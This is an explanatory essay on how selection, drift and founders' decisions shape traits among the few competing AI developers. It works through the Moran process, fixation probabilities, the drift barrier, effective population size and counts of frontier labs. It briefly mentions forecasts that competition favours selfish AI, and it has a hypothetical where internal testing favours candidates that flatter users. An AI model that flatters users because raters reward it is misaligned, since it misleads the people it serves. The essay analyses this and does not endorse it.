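# Selection, chance and founders' decisions when only a few AI developers compete

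## What are selection and drift, and why does the number of competitors matter?

Evolutionary theory explains how a population changes when its members differ, pass their differences on, and leave unequal numbers of successors. Biologists developed it for animals and plants, but it does not depend on genes, and economists and other social scientists have long applied it to firms, customs and ideas. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to AI systems. Developers copy and extend the systems that do well and drop the rest, so over many rounds the traits that help systems succeed should become common, whether or not anybody wanted them. Some conclude from this that competition will favour selfish AI.

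Such predictions are based on the assumption that there are many contests, because a slight advantage has little effect on one contest but adds up over thousands. But only about five developers make the most advanced AI systems. If competition shapes the values of AI systems, do predictions about those values still hold with so few competitors?

### Five competitors, two of them with a trait

Suppose five developers, A to E, each maintain one *lineage*, a series of models, each built from or patterned on the one before. Only A and B train their models to ask for permission before any step that the user cannot undo. That difference is *variation*. If A's next model also asks for permission because A reuses its training data and written guidelines, that is *inheritance*.

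A type's *fitness* is the expected rate at which it gains copies, successors or resources. If customers pay somewhat more for models that ask permission first, A and B have more money for their next models, and the permission-asking type is fitter. Fitness is usually expressed as relative fitness, r, which is one type's fitness divided by that of its rivals, so r = 1.1 means a 10% advantage. A habit that harms users can still be fit if it brings in revenue, because fitness does not measure merit.

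*Selection* is change in the make-up of the population because types differ in fitness. *Drift* is change due to chance in who survives or gets copied, regardless of type. Suppose a fire ruins D, and former staff of A start a company that takes D's place and keeps A's habits. The number of companies with the permission trait rises from two to three, but the trait did not cause the rise. A trait has reached *fixation* when all five companies carry it.

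The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces this contrast to the philosopher John Beatty, who described selection as discriminate sampling and drift as indiscriminate sampling. The standard illustration is a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. If 40% of the balls are red, a draw of 1,000 will be between 37% and 43% red about 95 times in 100. In a draw of five, exactly two balls are red only 35 times in 100, and none are red about 8 times in 100. If each sample determines the mix of colours in the next urn, the errors carry over from round to round. Small populations therefore fluctuate more, lose types sooner and reach fixation sooner.

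### The Moran process

The urn has no counterpart to reproduction. A model that does, and that most of the mathematics for small populations uses, is the Moran process, which carries the name of the statistician Patrick Moran. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, suggest picturing it as a roulette wheel. One step runs as follows:

1. Each member of the population gets a slice of the wheel in proportion to its fitness.
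2. A spin picks one member, and that member produces one identical copy.
3. A second draw, in which fitness plays no part, picks the member that the copy replaces. The parent itself may come up, and then nothing changes.
4. The population has the same size as before, and the next step begins.

Each step has a weighted draw to choose who is copied and an unweighted draw to choose who is replaced. With two carriers at r = 1.1 and three non-carriers at 1, the weights sum to 5.2, so a carrier is copied with probability 2.2/5.2, or 42.3%. The number of carriers rises only if that copy replaces a non-carrier, which has probability 3/5, so the overall chance of a rise is 25.4%. The chance of a fall is 23.1%, and in the remaining 51.5% of cases the number stays at two. Without any advantage (r = 1), the chances of a rise and a fall are both 24%.

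The steps continue until every member carries the trait or none does. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) calls these the two absorbing states. The process only copies what is already there, so a lost trait cannot come back. The *fixation probability* is the chance that a type which starts as a single copy ends up as the whole population.

For a neutral type, one with neither advantage nor disadvantage, the answer follows from a short argument. Write P(i) for the chance that the trait eventually takes over when i members carry it. One step later there are i − 1, i or i + 1 carriers, so

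P(i) = (chance of a fall) × P(i − 1) + (chance of no change) × P(i) + (chance of a rise) × P(i + 1).

For a neutral trait a rise and a fall are equally likely, and the equation reduces to

P(i + 1) − P(i) = P(i) − P(i − 1).

Each additional carrier therefore adds the same amount to the chance of takeover. That chance is 0 with no carriers and 1 with five, so each carrier adds 1/5. A neutral newcomer takes over with probability 1/5, and the habit shared by the two permission-asking developers takes over with probability 2/5. In a population of N competitors, the probability is 1/N for one carrier and i/N for i carriers.

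The same result follows without algebra. After enough steps, all members descend from just one of the original five, and if no type has an advantage, each of the five is equally likely to be that ancestor.

The result does not depend on the details of the Moran process, which matters because that process is not a realistic model of how AI companies replace one another. Traulsen and Hauert show that the fixation probability is 1/N in any process where the number of carriers changes by one at a time and is as likely to rise as to fall. Taylor and colleagues therefore use 1/N as a benchmark. Selection favours the newcomer's type replacing the residents if its fixation probability is above 1/N, and opposes it if the probability is below 1/N. The benchmark is 20% for five competitors and 0.1% for a thousand.

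Neutral traits take over small populations no more often than large ones. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues give the rate at which one type replaces another as N × ρ × u, where N is the population size, ρ is the fixation probability and u is the rate at which each member produces the new type. For a neutral type ρ is 1/N, so N cancels and the rate is u. A large population produces more newcomers, but each has a smaller chance of taking over. Population size does affect how long the outcome stays open once a trait appears. For two neutral carriers among five, Traulsen and Hauert's equation for the waiting time gives an average of about 14.6 steps until the trait has taken over or vanished, or roughly three replacements per member. For 40 carriers among 100, it gives about 67 replacements per member.

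### Imitation in place of death

Developers sometimes go out of business, but more often they change by adopting something a rival does. Traulsen and Hauert note that the same mathematics can describe cultural evolution, in which successful behaviour spreads through imitation. *Evolutionary games on graphs* presents even the Moran process as a kind of imitation, in which one member in effect replaces its own strategy with another's. If C begins to train its models to ask for permission because A does, the number of developers that do this rises from two to three, just as it would if C had closed and a copy of A had opened.

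A model that fits this reading more directly is pairwise comparison. It draws two competitors at random, one as the possible imitator and one as the role model. The imitator compares payoffs (here, say, revenue) and adopts the role model's practice with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(w × (imitator's payoff − role model's payoff))).

The parameter w, the *intensity of selection*, sets how strongly payoff differences affect who gets copied. If the role model earns one unit more than the imitator, the imitator switches half the time at w = 0, 73% of the time at w = 1, and almost always at w = 10. The formula also allows for mistakes. At w = 1, a company adopts the practice of a rival that earns one unit *less* in 27% of comparisons. That seems realistic for companies, since an outsider rarely knows which practice brought in a rival's money.

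The two readings differ in what gets copied. The Moran process copies the whole member, so a trait can spread merely because it belongs to a lineage that succeeds for other reasons, which biologists call *hitchhiking*. A company that imitates a rival, however, can take one practice and leave the rest. The passing of traits between lineages, whether through imitation, hiring or training on a rival's outputs, is called *horizontal transfer*. How much hitchhiking to expect among AI developers therefore depends on whether they copy each other entirely or one practice at a time.

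### The evolutionarily stable strategy

The permission trait so far had a fixed advantage. Often, though, a practice pays according to how many others follow it, and evolutionary game theory deals with that case. Its central concept comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who introduced it together with George Price to explain why animals seldom fight to the death. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, defines an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, by two conditions. Strategy I is an ESS if, against every alternative J, either

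- I earns more against I than J does, or
- the two earn the same against I, and I earns more against J than J earns against itself.

Without the second condition, a practice could count as an ESS even though drift could let a rival practice in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) has an example that applies easily to developers. Suppose two developers who both use a new standard for reporting accidents earn 2 each when they deal with each other, while every other pairing earns 1 each. Where nobody uses the standard, a lone adopter earns 1 like everyone else, so selection neither favors nor opposes the standard. If a second adopter appears by chance, the two earn 2 when they deal with each other, and the standard spreads. The old habit is therefore not an ESS, even though no single developer gains by leaving it. The standard is an ESS, because once everyone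 uses it, a developer who drops it falls from 2 to 1.

A game can have more than one evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Maynard Smith notes that the population's initial composition then determines which one it settles on, so even in the classical theory, chance differences at the start can affect the outcome.

The classical theory leaves no room for chance as a trait spreads. It is usually paired with the replicator equation, in which the share x of a type grows at the rate x × (fitness of the type − average fitness). With 40% carriers at r = 1.1, average fitness is 1.04 and the share grows at 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 per unit of time. The share always keeps growing until almost everyone carries the trait. The equation has no term for luck because it describes an infinitely large population, where individuals' good and bad luck averages out. Some predictions change in kind when the population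 is finite. In certain games the equation leads to a permanent mixture of two types, but in a finite population without new variants, one of them must eventually take over. According to Traulsen and Hauert, the average time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the population.

The ESS rests on the same assumption. According to Nowak and colleagues, its conditions imply that selection opposes the spread of infinitesimally small fractions of newcomers in an infinitely large population. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an equivalent definition, in which a strategy is an ESS if it has an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which any newcomers earn less than the residents. The barrier can be any share above zero. A 10% barrier gives solid protection among a million competitors, but among five, a single newcomer already makes up 20% of the population and so exceeds it.

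### Selection, drift and deliberate decision

Maynard Smith contrasted human conflicts, where people choose strategies by reason to satisfy their desires, with animal contests, where selection determines the strategies. Both processes can shape AI developers, because they compete and people run them. The number of permission-asking developers can therefore rise from two to three in a third way. Suppose the head of C reads about an accident and orders that C's models must ask permission first, although no customer requested it and A's revenue has not changed. This is a *founder decision*, a deliberate choice by the few people who control a developer. It differs from drift because the choice concerns the trait itself, and from selection because the trait's success did not influence the choice.

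The lines between selection, drift and decision are not always sharp. If the head of C gives the same order because A's revenue is climbing, she is imitating success, which is a social form of selection. If she sees no difference between the two practices and picks one on a whim, the change is effectively drift. If she expects the change to attract customers, her order is still a decision, but if it does attract them and rivals follow for that reason, their copying is selection.

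Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, interpreted the economic system as a mechanism that selects among firms, so that economists could keep much of their analysis without assuming that managers know how to maximise profit. In the summary by Econlib, an online library of economics, the surviving firms are those whose managers came close to maximum profit "by luck or by design". The distinction did not matter for Alchian's purpose, but it matters for predicting the values of AI, because luck and design need not favour the same values the next time.

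Philosophers also dispute where drift ends and selection begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Robert Brandon's view with Roberta Millstein's. Suppose permission-asking models have a real advantage, but A and B still lose out. Brandon counts any deviation from the expected result through sampling error as drift. Millstein defines drift and selection by the process, so if the trait made a causal difference to who succeeded, the process was selection, however improbable the result. The dispute is partly about words. On either definition, the unexpected result is more likely in a small population, and both processes can act on the same trait in the same population.

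The models account for drift better than they account for decisions. In the Moran process, a trait that has disappeared cannot return, and one that all five competitors share cannot be lost. Traulsen and Hauert call such dynamics non-innovative and contrast them with models in which individuals pick the best reply to their situation even if nobody currently uses it. A company's leaders can also pick a reply that nobody uses, whether or not it is the best, so fixation among AI developers lasts only until a leader decides to change. With a thousand developers, one such decision would shift the share of carriers by a tenth of a percentage point, and other leaders' decisions would largely offset it unless they leaned the same way. With five developers, it shifts the share by twenty percentage points.

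## How much does selection weaken when only five compete?

For the two permission-asking developers with a 10% advantage, the chance of a rise (25.4%) divided by the chance of a fall (23.1%) is 1.1, which is r. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, call this ratio the forward bias. In the standard Moran process, it equals r regardless of the population size or the number of carriers. Having only five competitors therefore reduces the number of rises a type needs to take over without changing the odds of a single rise against a single fall. With so few rises needed, a short run of luck can decide the outcome before a small bias has had time to add up.

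### The fixation formula

The chance of takeover follows from the equation for P(i) that gave the neutral result. With unequal chances of a rise and a fall, that equation rearranges to

P(i + 1) − P(i) = (1/r) × (P(i) − P(i − 1)).

Each additional carrier now adds 1/r times as much to the chance of takeover as the one before. The first carrier adds P(1), the second P(1)/r, the third P(1)/r², and so on. With all N members carrying the trait, takeover is complete, so the N contributions sum to 1:

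P(1) × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.

The bracket is a geometric series, and summing it gives the fixation probability of a single newcomer:

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

When r = 1, the fraction becomes 0/0, but each of the N terms in the series equals 1, so the result is the neutral 1/N. With five competitors and r = 1.1, the five carriers contribute 0.240, 0.218, 0.198, 0.180 and 0.164. A trait that starts with one carrier therefore wins 24.0% of the time, and a trait that starts with two wins 45.8% of the time, compared with 40% without any advantage.

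| Relative fitness r | Fixation probability, N = 5 | Fixation probability, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.000003 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| 1.01 | 0.204 | 0.016 |
| 1.1 | 0.240 | 0.091 |
| 1.2 | 0.279 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A newcomer with a 10% advantage wins more often among five than among a hundred because one member of five already makes up 20% of the population. The advantage multiplies the newcomer's chance by 1.2 among five and by 9 among a hundred, relative to the neutral benchmark. Equal starting shares make the comparison fairer. If 40% of the population carry the trait at r = 1.1, it has a 46% chance of taking over in a population of five and a 98% chance in a population of 100.

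The gap is even wider for harmful traits. Among five competitors, a type with a 10% disadvantage that starts as a single copy takes over 16% of the time, which is not much less often than a neutral type. Among a hundred, it takes over about three times in a million.

### An advantage has to exceed 1/N

Write s for the advantage, so that s = r − 1. For small s the formula is close to

ρ ≈ s / (1 − e^(−N × s)).

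If N × s is far above 1, the exponential term is negligible and ρ is about s. If N × s is far below 1, the denominator is about N × s and ρ is about 1/N, as it would be with no advantage. The change between the two cases comes around s = 1/N, which is an advantage of 20% for five competitors, 1% for a hundred and 0.0001% for a million.

The threshold is gradual. An advantage of exactly 1/N raises the newcomer's probability of taking over to 1.4 times the neutral value among five competitors and 1.6 times among a hundred, so luck still strongly affects the outcome. Selection clearly outweighs drift only when the advantage is well above 1/N.

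Predictions about AI usually concern the long run, in which new variants keep appearing and types replace each other repeatedly. Taylor and colleagues show that, with constant fitness, the chance that the fitter type replaces the other, divided by the chance of the reverse, is r^(N−1). For a 10% advantage (r = 1.1), this ratio is 1.46 with five competitors and about 12,500 with a hundred. If new variants are rare and arise equally often in both directions, the fitter type would hold the whole population about 59% of the time among five competitors and more than 99.9% of the time among a hundred. A forecast that a trait with this advantage will prevail among five developers is therefore only a little more reliable than a coin toss.

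Selection can still be strong among five competitors if the advantage is large. At r = 2, the same ratio is 16, and the fitter type holds the population 94% of the time. A habit that halves a developer's fitness takes over from a single copy in only 3% of cases. To hold the population 90% of the time, a type needs an advantage of 73% among five competitors and 2.2% among a hundred. If some trait really doubled the rate at which a lineage gains successors, it would be reasonable to predict that the trait would spread, even with five developers.

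A single newcomer with r = 2 still fails about half the time in either population. Most of the risk comes at the very start. When its numbers first change, they rise with probability 2/3 and fall with probability 1/3, and a lone carrier goes extinct if they fall. Adding competitors does not reduce that early risk.

The formula also covers companies that imitate one another. In the pairwise comparison model, the ratio of the two switching rates takes the place of r. For a one-unit difference in earnings and an intensity of selection w of 1, the switching rates are 73% and 27%, so r is 2.7 and the better practice spreads from one company to all five in 64% of cases. If the difference in earnings is the same but w is 0.1, because outsiders can hardly tell which practice earned the money, the rates are 52.5% and 47.5%, r drops to about 1.1, and the better practice takes over in only 24% of cases.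 The strength of selection among AI developers therefore depends partly on how well they can tell why their competitors succeed.

### Nearly neutral evolution and the drift barrier

Geneticists have used the same threshold for half a century. In the 1960s, new laboratory methods revealed far more genetic variation than they had expected. According to the review *Molecular Population Genetics*, Motoo Kimura thought that selection could not have maintained all this variation, or driven so many protein changes, without causing more deaths and lost offspring than a population could bear. He proposed that most of the variants were neutral and that drift determined whether they spread or disappeared.

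Tomoko Ohta then extended this into the nearly neutral theory, which adds a class of mutations with small, mostly harmful effects. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* states the theory in terms of the selection coefficient s multiplied by the effective population size N, which is the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. If the product is far above 10, selection determines the outcome. If it is far below 1, the mutation behaves as if neutral. In between, selection and drift both matter. The mutations Ohta added have an s near 1/N. Her theory predicts that harmful changes accumulate in small populations, because selection there is too weak to remove them.

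In a population of a million, selection and chance both matter when an advantage is between one part in a million and one part in a hundred thousand. With five competitors, the same cut-offs become 20% and 200%. Geneticists devised the rule for small effects, so the upper figure is unreliable. Still, most commercial advantages plausibly attributable to a model's character would fall within or below that range. Ohta's prediction also carries over, so selection among five developers would often fail to remove a habit that reduces a developer's fitness by 10%.

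The biologist Michael Lynch extended the argument by asking how good selection can make a trait. His main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations do harm, so selection should favour ever more accurate copying of DNA. But each improvement leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the next one brings a smaller advantage. According to Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, this process ends at the *drift barrier*, where the advantage falls below 1/(2N). N is the effective population size, and it is doubled because animals and plants carry two copies of each gene. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes the same limit in terms of fixation. As the benefit of fewer errors shrinks, the chance that a more accurate type takes over falls to 1/N, the same as for a mutation with no effect on fitness.

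A hypothetical case shows how a drift barrier would work among developers. Suppose a first safety filter gives a developer a 50% advantage because customers had been leaving over harmful outputs, a better filter adds 15%, and a third version adds 5%. If each version starts with a single adopter among five competitors, the three versions take over with probabilities of 38%, 26% and 22%, compared with 20% for a change that has no effect. Competition clearly favors the first filter but barely favors the third. Among a thousand competitors, all three advantages would be far above the threshold of 0.1%. With only five, the later refinements would depend on someone deciding to make them.

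The evidence for the drift barrier in biology is good at the largest scale and weaker at smaller scales. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that mutation rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to effective population size, across a thousandfold range of sizes. It also reports that enzymes in secondary metabolism, which is less central to keeping a cell alive, are on average about 30 times less efficient than those in central metabolism. This fits the idea that selection stops improving a part once further gains matter too little.

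However, according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, it is less clear whether the theory explains differences within mammals, or even within vertebrates, where population sizes vary much less. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* reports that the human mutation rate per division of the cells that produce eggs and sperm is among the lowest known, although humans are far fewer than bacteria. Population size is therefore only one influence on the mutation rate. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists two others: some mutations are beneficial, and accurate copying takes time and energy. The comparison across species thus supports the 1/N rule as a rough guide to where selection stops working, but not as a way to calculate a trait's exact quality from the number of competitors.

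### Buri's fruit flies

Comparisons between species are indirect, since nobody watched the mutation rates evolve. In 1956 the geneticist Peter Buri published an experiment that observed drift directly, generation by generation, in many small, isolated populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. He followed two variants, bw and bw75, of a gene for eye colour. Flies with two copies of bw, two of bw75, or one of each have visibly different eyes, so he could count the copies of each variant by looking at the flies.

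*Sampling alleles, genetic drift and effective population size* (Januario, Viol and Rabosky, 2024) describes Buri's procedure. Each population had eight females and eight males, and so 32 copies of the gene, half of each variant at the start. Buri founded each new generation with a random sample of the same number of offspring. He tracked 212 populations. Lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013) cover part of the experiment, in which 105 populations of 16 flies went through 19 generations of about 14 days each.

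All the populations started alike and lived in the same conditions, yet they diverged. According to a textbook figure by Macmillan, some ended up with only bw and others with only bw75. Random sampling makes such divergence likely from the start. If each new gene copy is an independent draw, only 14% of populations, or about 15 of the 105, should still be split exactly evenly after one generation.

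Drift also reduces variety within each population. Geneticists measure this variety by heterozygosity, here the chance that two gene copies drawn at random are different variants. It starts at 0.5, and with 32 copies drift should remove 1/32 of it per generation, leaving 0.27 after 19 generations. The Mainz slides compare the observed values with this predicted curve and with a second one for 23 copies, which would leave 0.21. The second curve represents a population that drifts faster than its headcount implies, for example because a few flies produce most of the offspring.

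By the same arithmetic, five competitors would lose variety much faster than Buri's flies. Sampling five copies each generation removes a fifth of the remaining variety, so about half is gone after three generations. With 32 copies, as in Buri's experiment, losing half takes about 22 generations. Buri also had over a hundred populations with the same starting point, so he could see that drift had taken them in different directions. A historian of AI will have only one population, so its outcome will look inevitable.

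### Where the assumptions fail for companies

Buri replaced all his flies at once, whereas the Moran process replaces one member at a time. *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, a modelling paper on cultural change, also replaces one member at a time and gives mathematical simplicity as the reason. This restriction makes only a modest difference. Suppose all five places are refilled in every round, each with a copy of a member of the previous round chosen with probability proportional to fitness. A neutral newcomer's chance of taking over is still 20%, while the chance for a newcomer with a 10% advantage rises from 24% to 28%. Drift remains strong in this version, which is closer to the situation of developers that release new models at about the same time.

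Who gets replaced makes a bigger difference. In the standard process, a copy may displace a member of its own type, which changes nothing. Pecho and colleagues study *replacers*, whose copies always displace a rival type if there is one. Their examples are cancer cells, fungi, and people who argue only with those who disagree with them. The forward bias of a replacer with no other advantage is (N − 1)/(N − i), where i is the number of replacers. Among five competitors, it rises from 1 for a lone replacer to 4 when there are four of them. With these values, Taylor and colleagues' general formula gives a lone replacer a 31% chance of takeover, about the same as an ordinary 29% advantage would. Once four of the five are replacers, the remaining rival wins only 3% of the time instead of 20%. If developers with a certain trait took customers only from developers without it, that trait would be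 far more secure than you would expect from its revenue.

A constant population size is unrealistic because companies enter, merge and fail without anyone taking their place. If two of five leave, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%, and if five more enter, it falls to 10%. *A Nearly Neutral Model of Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection* describes a corresponding effect in genes, where more mutations fall into the range of weak selection as a population shrinks. A new company can also bring in a trait that no existing developer has, without displacing anyone.

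The assumption that r stays constant may be the most doubtful of all. It fails when the advantage of a practice depends on how many others follow it, a case that needs its own theory, and when conditions change. In a ten-year survey of a pond, selection on when a small crustacean goes dormant shifted with the number of predatory fish. *Fluctuating selection* gives an average selection coefficient of 0.017 and a standard deviation of 0.097, so the swings were almost six times as large as the average. If such swings are independent from year to year, their combined effect typically grows with the square root of time, while the effect of the average grows in proportion to time. At these values, the average would take about 33 years to match the combined effect of the swings.

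One also cannot always replace a changing r with its average. *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* simulates a type whose relative fitness is 5/6 for some generations and 6/5 for equally many. The geometric mean is exactly 1, but with drift this average no longer predicts how common the type will be. Part of the reason, which is easy to see with five competitors, is that a bad spell may remove the last carrier before the good spell arrives. For example, two years in which customers want speed could ruin a cautious developer, even if the next five years would have rewarded caution.

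The model also fails when companies grow at different rates, because a company can gain market share without replacing another. Suppose each of five developers starts with a fifth of the market, A doubles its sales every year and the others grow by 80%. A's share rises from 20% to 42% in ten years, while the number of companies stays at five. A's sales multiply by 2 each year instead of 1.8, an 11% advantage, and its share rises steadily because this example has no random drift. The formula would give one developer out of five with the same advantage about a 24% chance of winning.

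But this steady rise depends on steady growth. A failed training run, a lawsuit or a lucky discovery affects all of a developer's customers at once, so having a hundred million customers does not average out its luck as a hundred million independent competitors would. If A's edge averages 10% a year but its growth relative to its rivals typically swings by 40% from one year to the next, the edge takes about 16 years to add up to as much as the accumulated swings. The 20% threshold is therefore only a rough guide for firms. When growth is steady, advantages below the threshold can accumulate even though they would often be lost in the Moran process, while shocks to a whole company can outweigh advantages above it.

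## How many AI lineages are competing?

A 10% advantage is half the 1/N threshold with five competitors and five times the threshold with 50, so anyone who models AI competition has to choose how many competitors to include. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model how AI companies react to regulators. They assume 50 companies, but also ask whether to count a wide range of companies or only the few that work on general-purpose AI. If new variants keep appearing, a type with a lasting 10% advantage would hold the whole population about 99% of the time with 50 companies and 59% of the time with five.

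The number also depends on whether we count companies, models or the variants a developer tries in training. Companies copy each other or fail, new models replace old ones, and a developer discards most of the variants it tries.

### Developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The strictest count of developers includes only those whose models have held the record on this index. Together, Epoch AI, the technology news site The Decoder and the data-visualisation site Globaia name record-holders from only three developers since GPT-4 set the record in March 2023: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

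A looser count includes every developer within a certain distance of the leader. In Epoch AI's scores for models released up to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.3 points.

| Cut-off | Developers it adds | Total (at least) | Advantage equal to 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has held the record | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 3 | 33% |
| Within 7 points of the leader | Meta | 4 | 25% |
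| Within 10 points | Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot | 7 | 14% |
| Within 13 points | DeepSeek, xAI | 9 | 11% |

Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 7 points correspond to about six months of progress and 13 points to about eleven. The usual figure of five developers falls between the cut-offs of 7 and 10 points. These counts are inexact because the scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro, 158.4 to 170.3, overlaps with its range for Meta's best model, 151.1 to 162.4.

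The count also falls whenever one developer jumps ahead. According to Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with 174 points. A developer then needed about 161 points, roughly the June record, to stay within 13 points of the leader. Epoch recalculates all scores when it adds models, so comparisons across months can be off by a few points.

A developer can influence the others without being near the record, though. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run and modify the models. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. A start-up can copy an open-weight model outright, which it cannot do with the leader's model. A loose cut-off is therefore more suitable than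 a strict one for studying which habits can spread. The loosest count comes from a tracker by the software vendor DemandSphere (2026), which listed 121 models from 23 providers in October, including the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The tracker is a weak source for who counts as a serious competitor, but it shows that companies are still entering the field, since two of the providers were new that week.

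### Changes of lead

GPT-4 held the lead for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the finding about GPT-4's lead to July.

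That count includes changes between models from the same developer, as when OpenAI's o3-pro overtook o3. Globaia counts only changes between developers and finds 12 from March 2023 to November 2026, or one every three to four months. Both counts are uncertain when scores are close. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In a later edition of Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, so by those scores the lead did not change.

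A developer can lose the lead without being replaced in the sense of the Moran process. When Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, OpenAI stayed in the population and its habits persisted. Survival does not depend on holding the record either, since Anthropic went without it from 2024 to June 2026 and remained one of the strongest developers. But the frequent changes of lead suggest that any reward for leading also moves quickly between developers. If customers and investors follow the record, they favour one developer's habits for a few months and then another's, so a habit has little time to spread just because the leader has it.

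### Versions, families and running copies

Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, about one version every two months. These versions are generations of one lineage, and counting them as five competitors would be like adding up Buri's flies over all 19 generations.

At that pace, five developers would release a total of 30 versions a year. If every release were a step of the Moran process, with a developer copying one chosen at random, a neutral habit shared by two developers would take half a year on average (14.6 steps) to spread to all five or disappear. But a new version usually keeps its own developer's habits. If only one release in ten were such a step, the average time would be about five years.

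Developers also sell several models at once. GPT-5.4 came in standard, Pro, Mini and Nano versions, and versions like these usually share written guidelines and much of their training data. If OpenAI decides that its models should ask for permission, all four may change together. The 121 models on DemandSphere's tracker therefore represent far fewer than 121 independent competitors.

Running copies are the most numerous unit. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Globaia, about 30,000 AI agents did research and engineering simultaneously on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Copies of the same model do not differ in anything they could pass on, so selection cannot act on them, however many there are. Selection could act on them if copies kept their own notes or instructions and successful copies passed these on to new ones. N could then be in the tens of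 thousands, and an advantage of a hundredth of a percent would be above the threshold.

### Effective population size

Even with the right unit, a headcount can understate drift. Biologists correct for this with the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. The idealised population has a constant size, and every member has the same chance of leaving copies.

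The first correction is for changes in size. When all members are replaced at once, drift removes about 1/N of the remaining variety per generation. These losses roughly add up over time, so the effective size is the one whose loss per generation equals the average loss:

1/Nₑ = average of 1/N over the generations.

Nₑ is the harmonic mean of the generation sizes. For three generations with 100, 100 and 5 members, the average of 1/N is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.20)/3 = 0.073, so Nₑ is about 14, while the ordinary average is 68. Almost all of the loss occurs in the generation with five members, and the larger generations do little to make up for it.

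The same would apply to AI if a crowded field shrank to five developers and then grew again. If a hundred start-ups appeared in 2030 and all built on models from those five, they would begin with whatever habits the five happened to have. A habit that had disappeared would return only if someone reinvented it. Biologists use the term *founder effect* for a lasting difference that arises because a new population began from a few unrepresentative members.

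The second correction is for unequal influence. Suppose five developers are the source of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% of all copying, for reasons that have nothing to do with the trait in question. Two copies picked at random come from the same source with probability

0.40² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.285.

In a population of N equally influential members, this probability would be 1/N. The five developers therefore produce as much drift as 3.5 equally influential ones would (1/0.285 ≈ 3.5).

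Economists apply the same formula to market shares and call the result the effective number of competitors. A market with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% also has 3.5 effective competitors, but that number measures how concentrated sales are, and sales can be a poor guide to copying. If one developer has 90% of the market and four others have 2.5% each, the effective number of competitors is 1.2, yet there is no drift if no developer fails or copies another. Five developers with equal sales count as five effective competitors, but if they all take their safety training from the same small laboratory, the effective number of sources for that practice is one. Market shares would give the right effective population size only if each developer were copied in proportion to its sales.

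### Selection inside a developer

Before releasing a model, a developer can try many variants of the training recipe, test the results and keep the best. There can therefore be many candidates even with only five developers, so small advantages can add up.

Suppose a developer tests thousands of candidates and, after each round, refills the pool with variants of those that passed. At first, 1% of the candidates flatter the user. If flattering candidates pass 10% more often than others, their ratio to the rest grows by 10% per round, and they make up half the pool after about 48 rounds. If they pass twice as often, this takes seven rounds. Among five companies, by contrast, a single newcomer with a 10% advantage loses 76% of the time.

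The developer, however, sets the criterion for selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this process to domestication, in which breeders can select animals for docility as well as strength. Strong selection inside a developer therefore need not favor the traits that would win in the market. If A's raters like flattery, its models may become more flattering even as customers leave because of it. A can run dozens of rounds of testing before the market reacts, so its internal criterion will usually prevail until someone there changes it.

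Selection acts only on what the tests pick up. If a developer keeps one candidate out of a thousand, it also keeps all of that candidate's other traits. For a trait unrelated to the test results, this amounts to drawing one candidate at random, so the effective population size (Nₑ) is 1 and all variety in that trait disappears in a single step. Having many candidates therefore strengthens selection for what the developer measures but leaves other traits almost entirely to chance. Candidates also share most of their data and code, and selection cannot remove a habit that all of them have. Much of training adjusts a single model step by step, without comparing candidates.

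### Horizontal transfer and distillation

Horizontal transfer can happen without deliberate imitation. If developer A's head of safety training moves to developer C, she brings habits that A never wrote down. Two developers that buy rated answers from the same supplier may end up with similar models even though neither has copied the other. Boudry and Friederich call such exchange pervasive in cultural evolution and expect natural selection to weaken as lineages mix.

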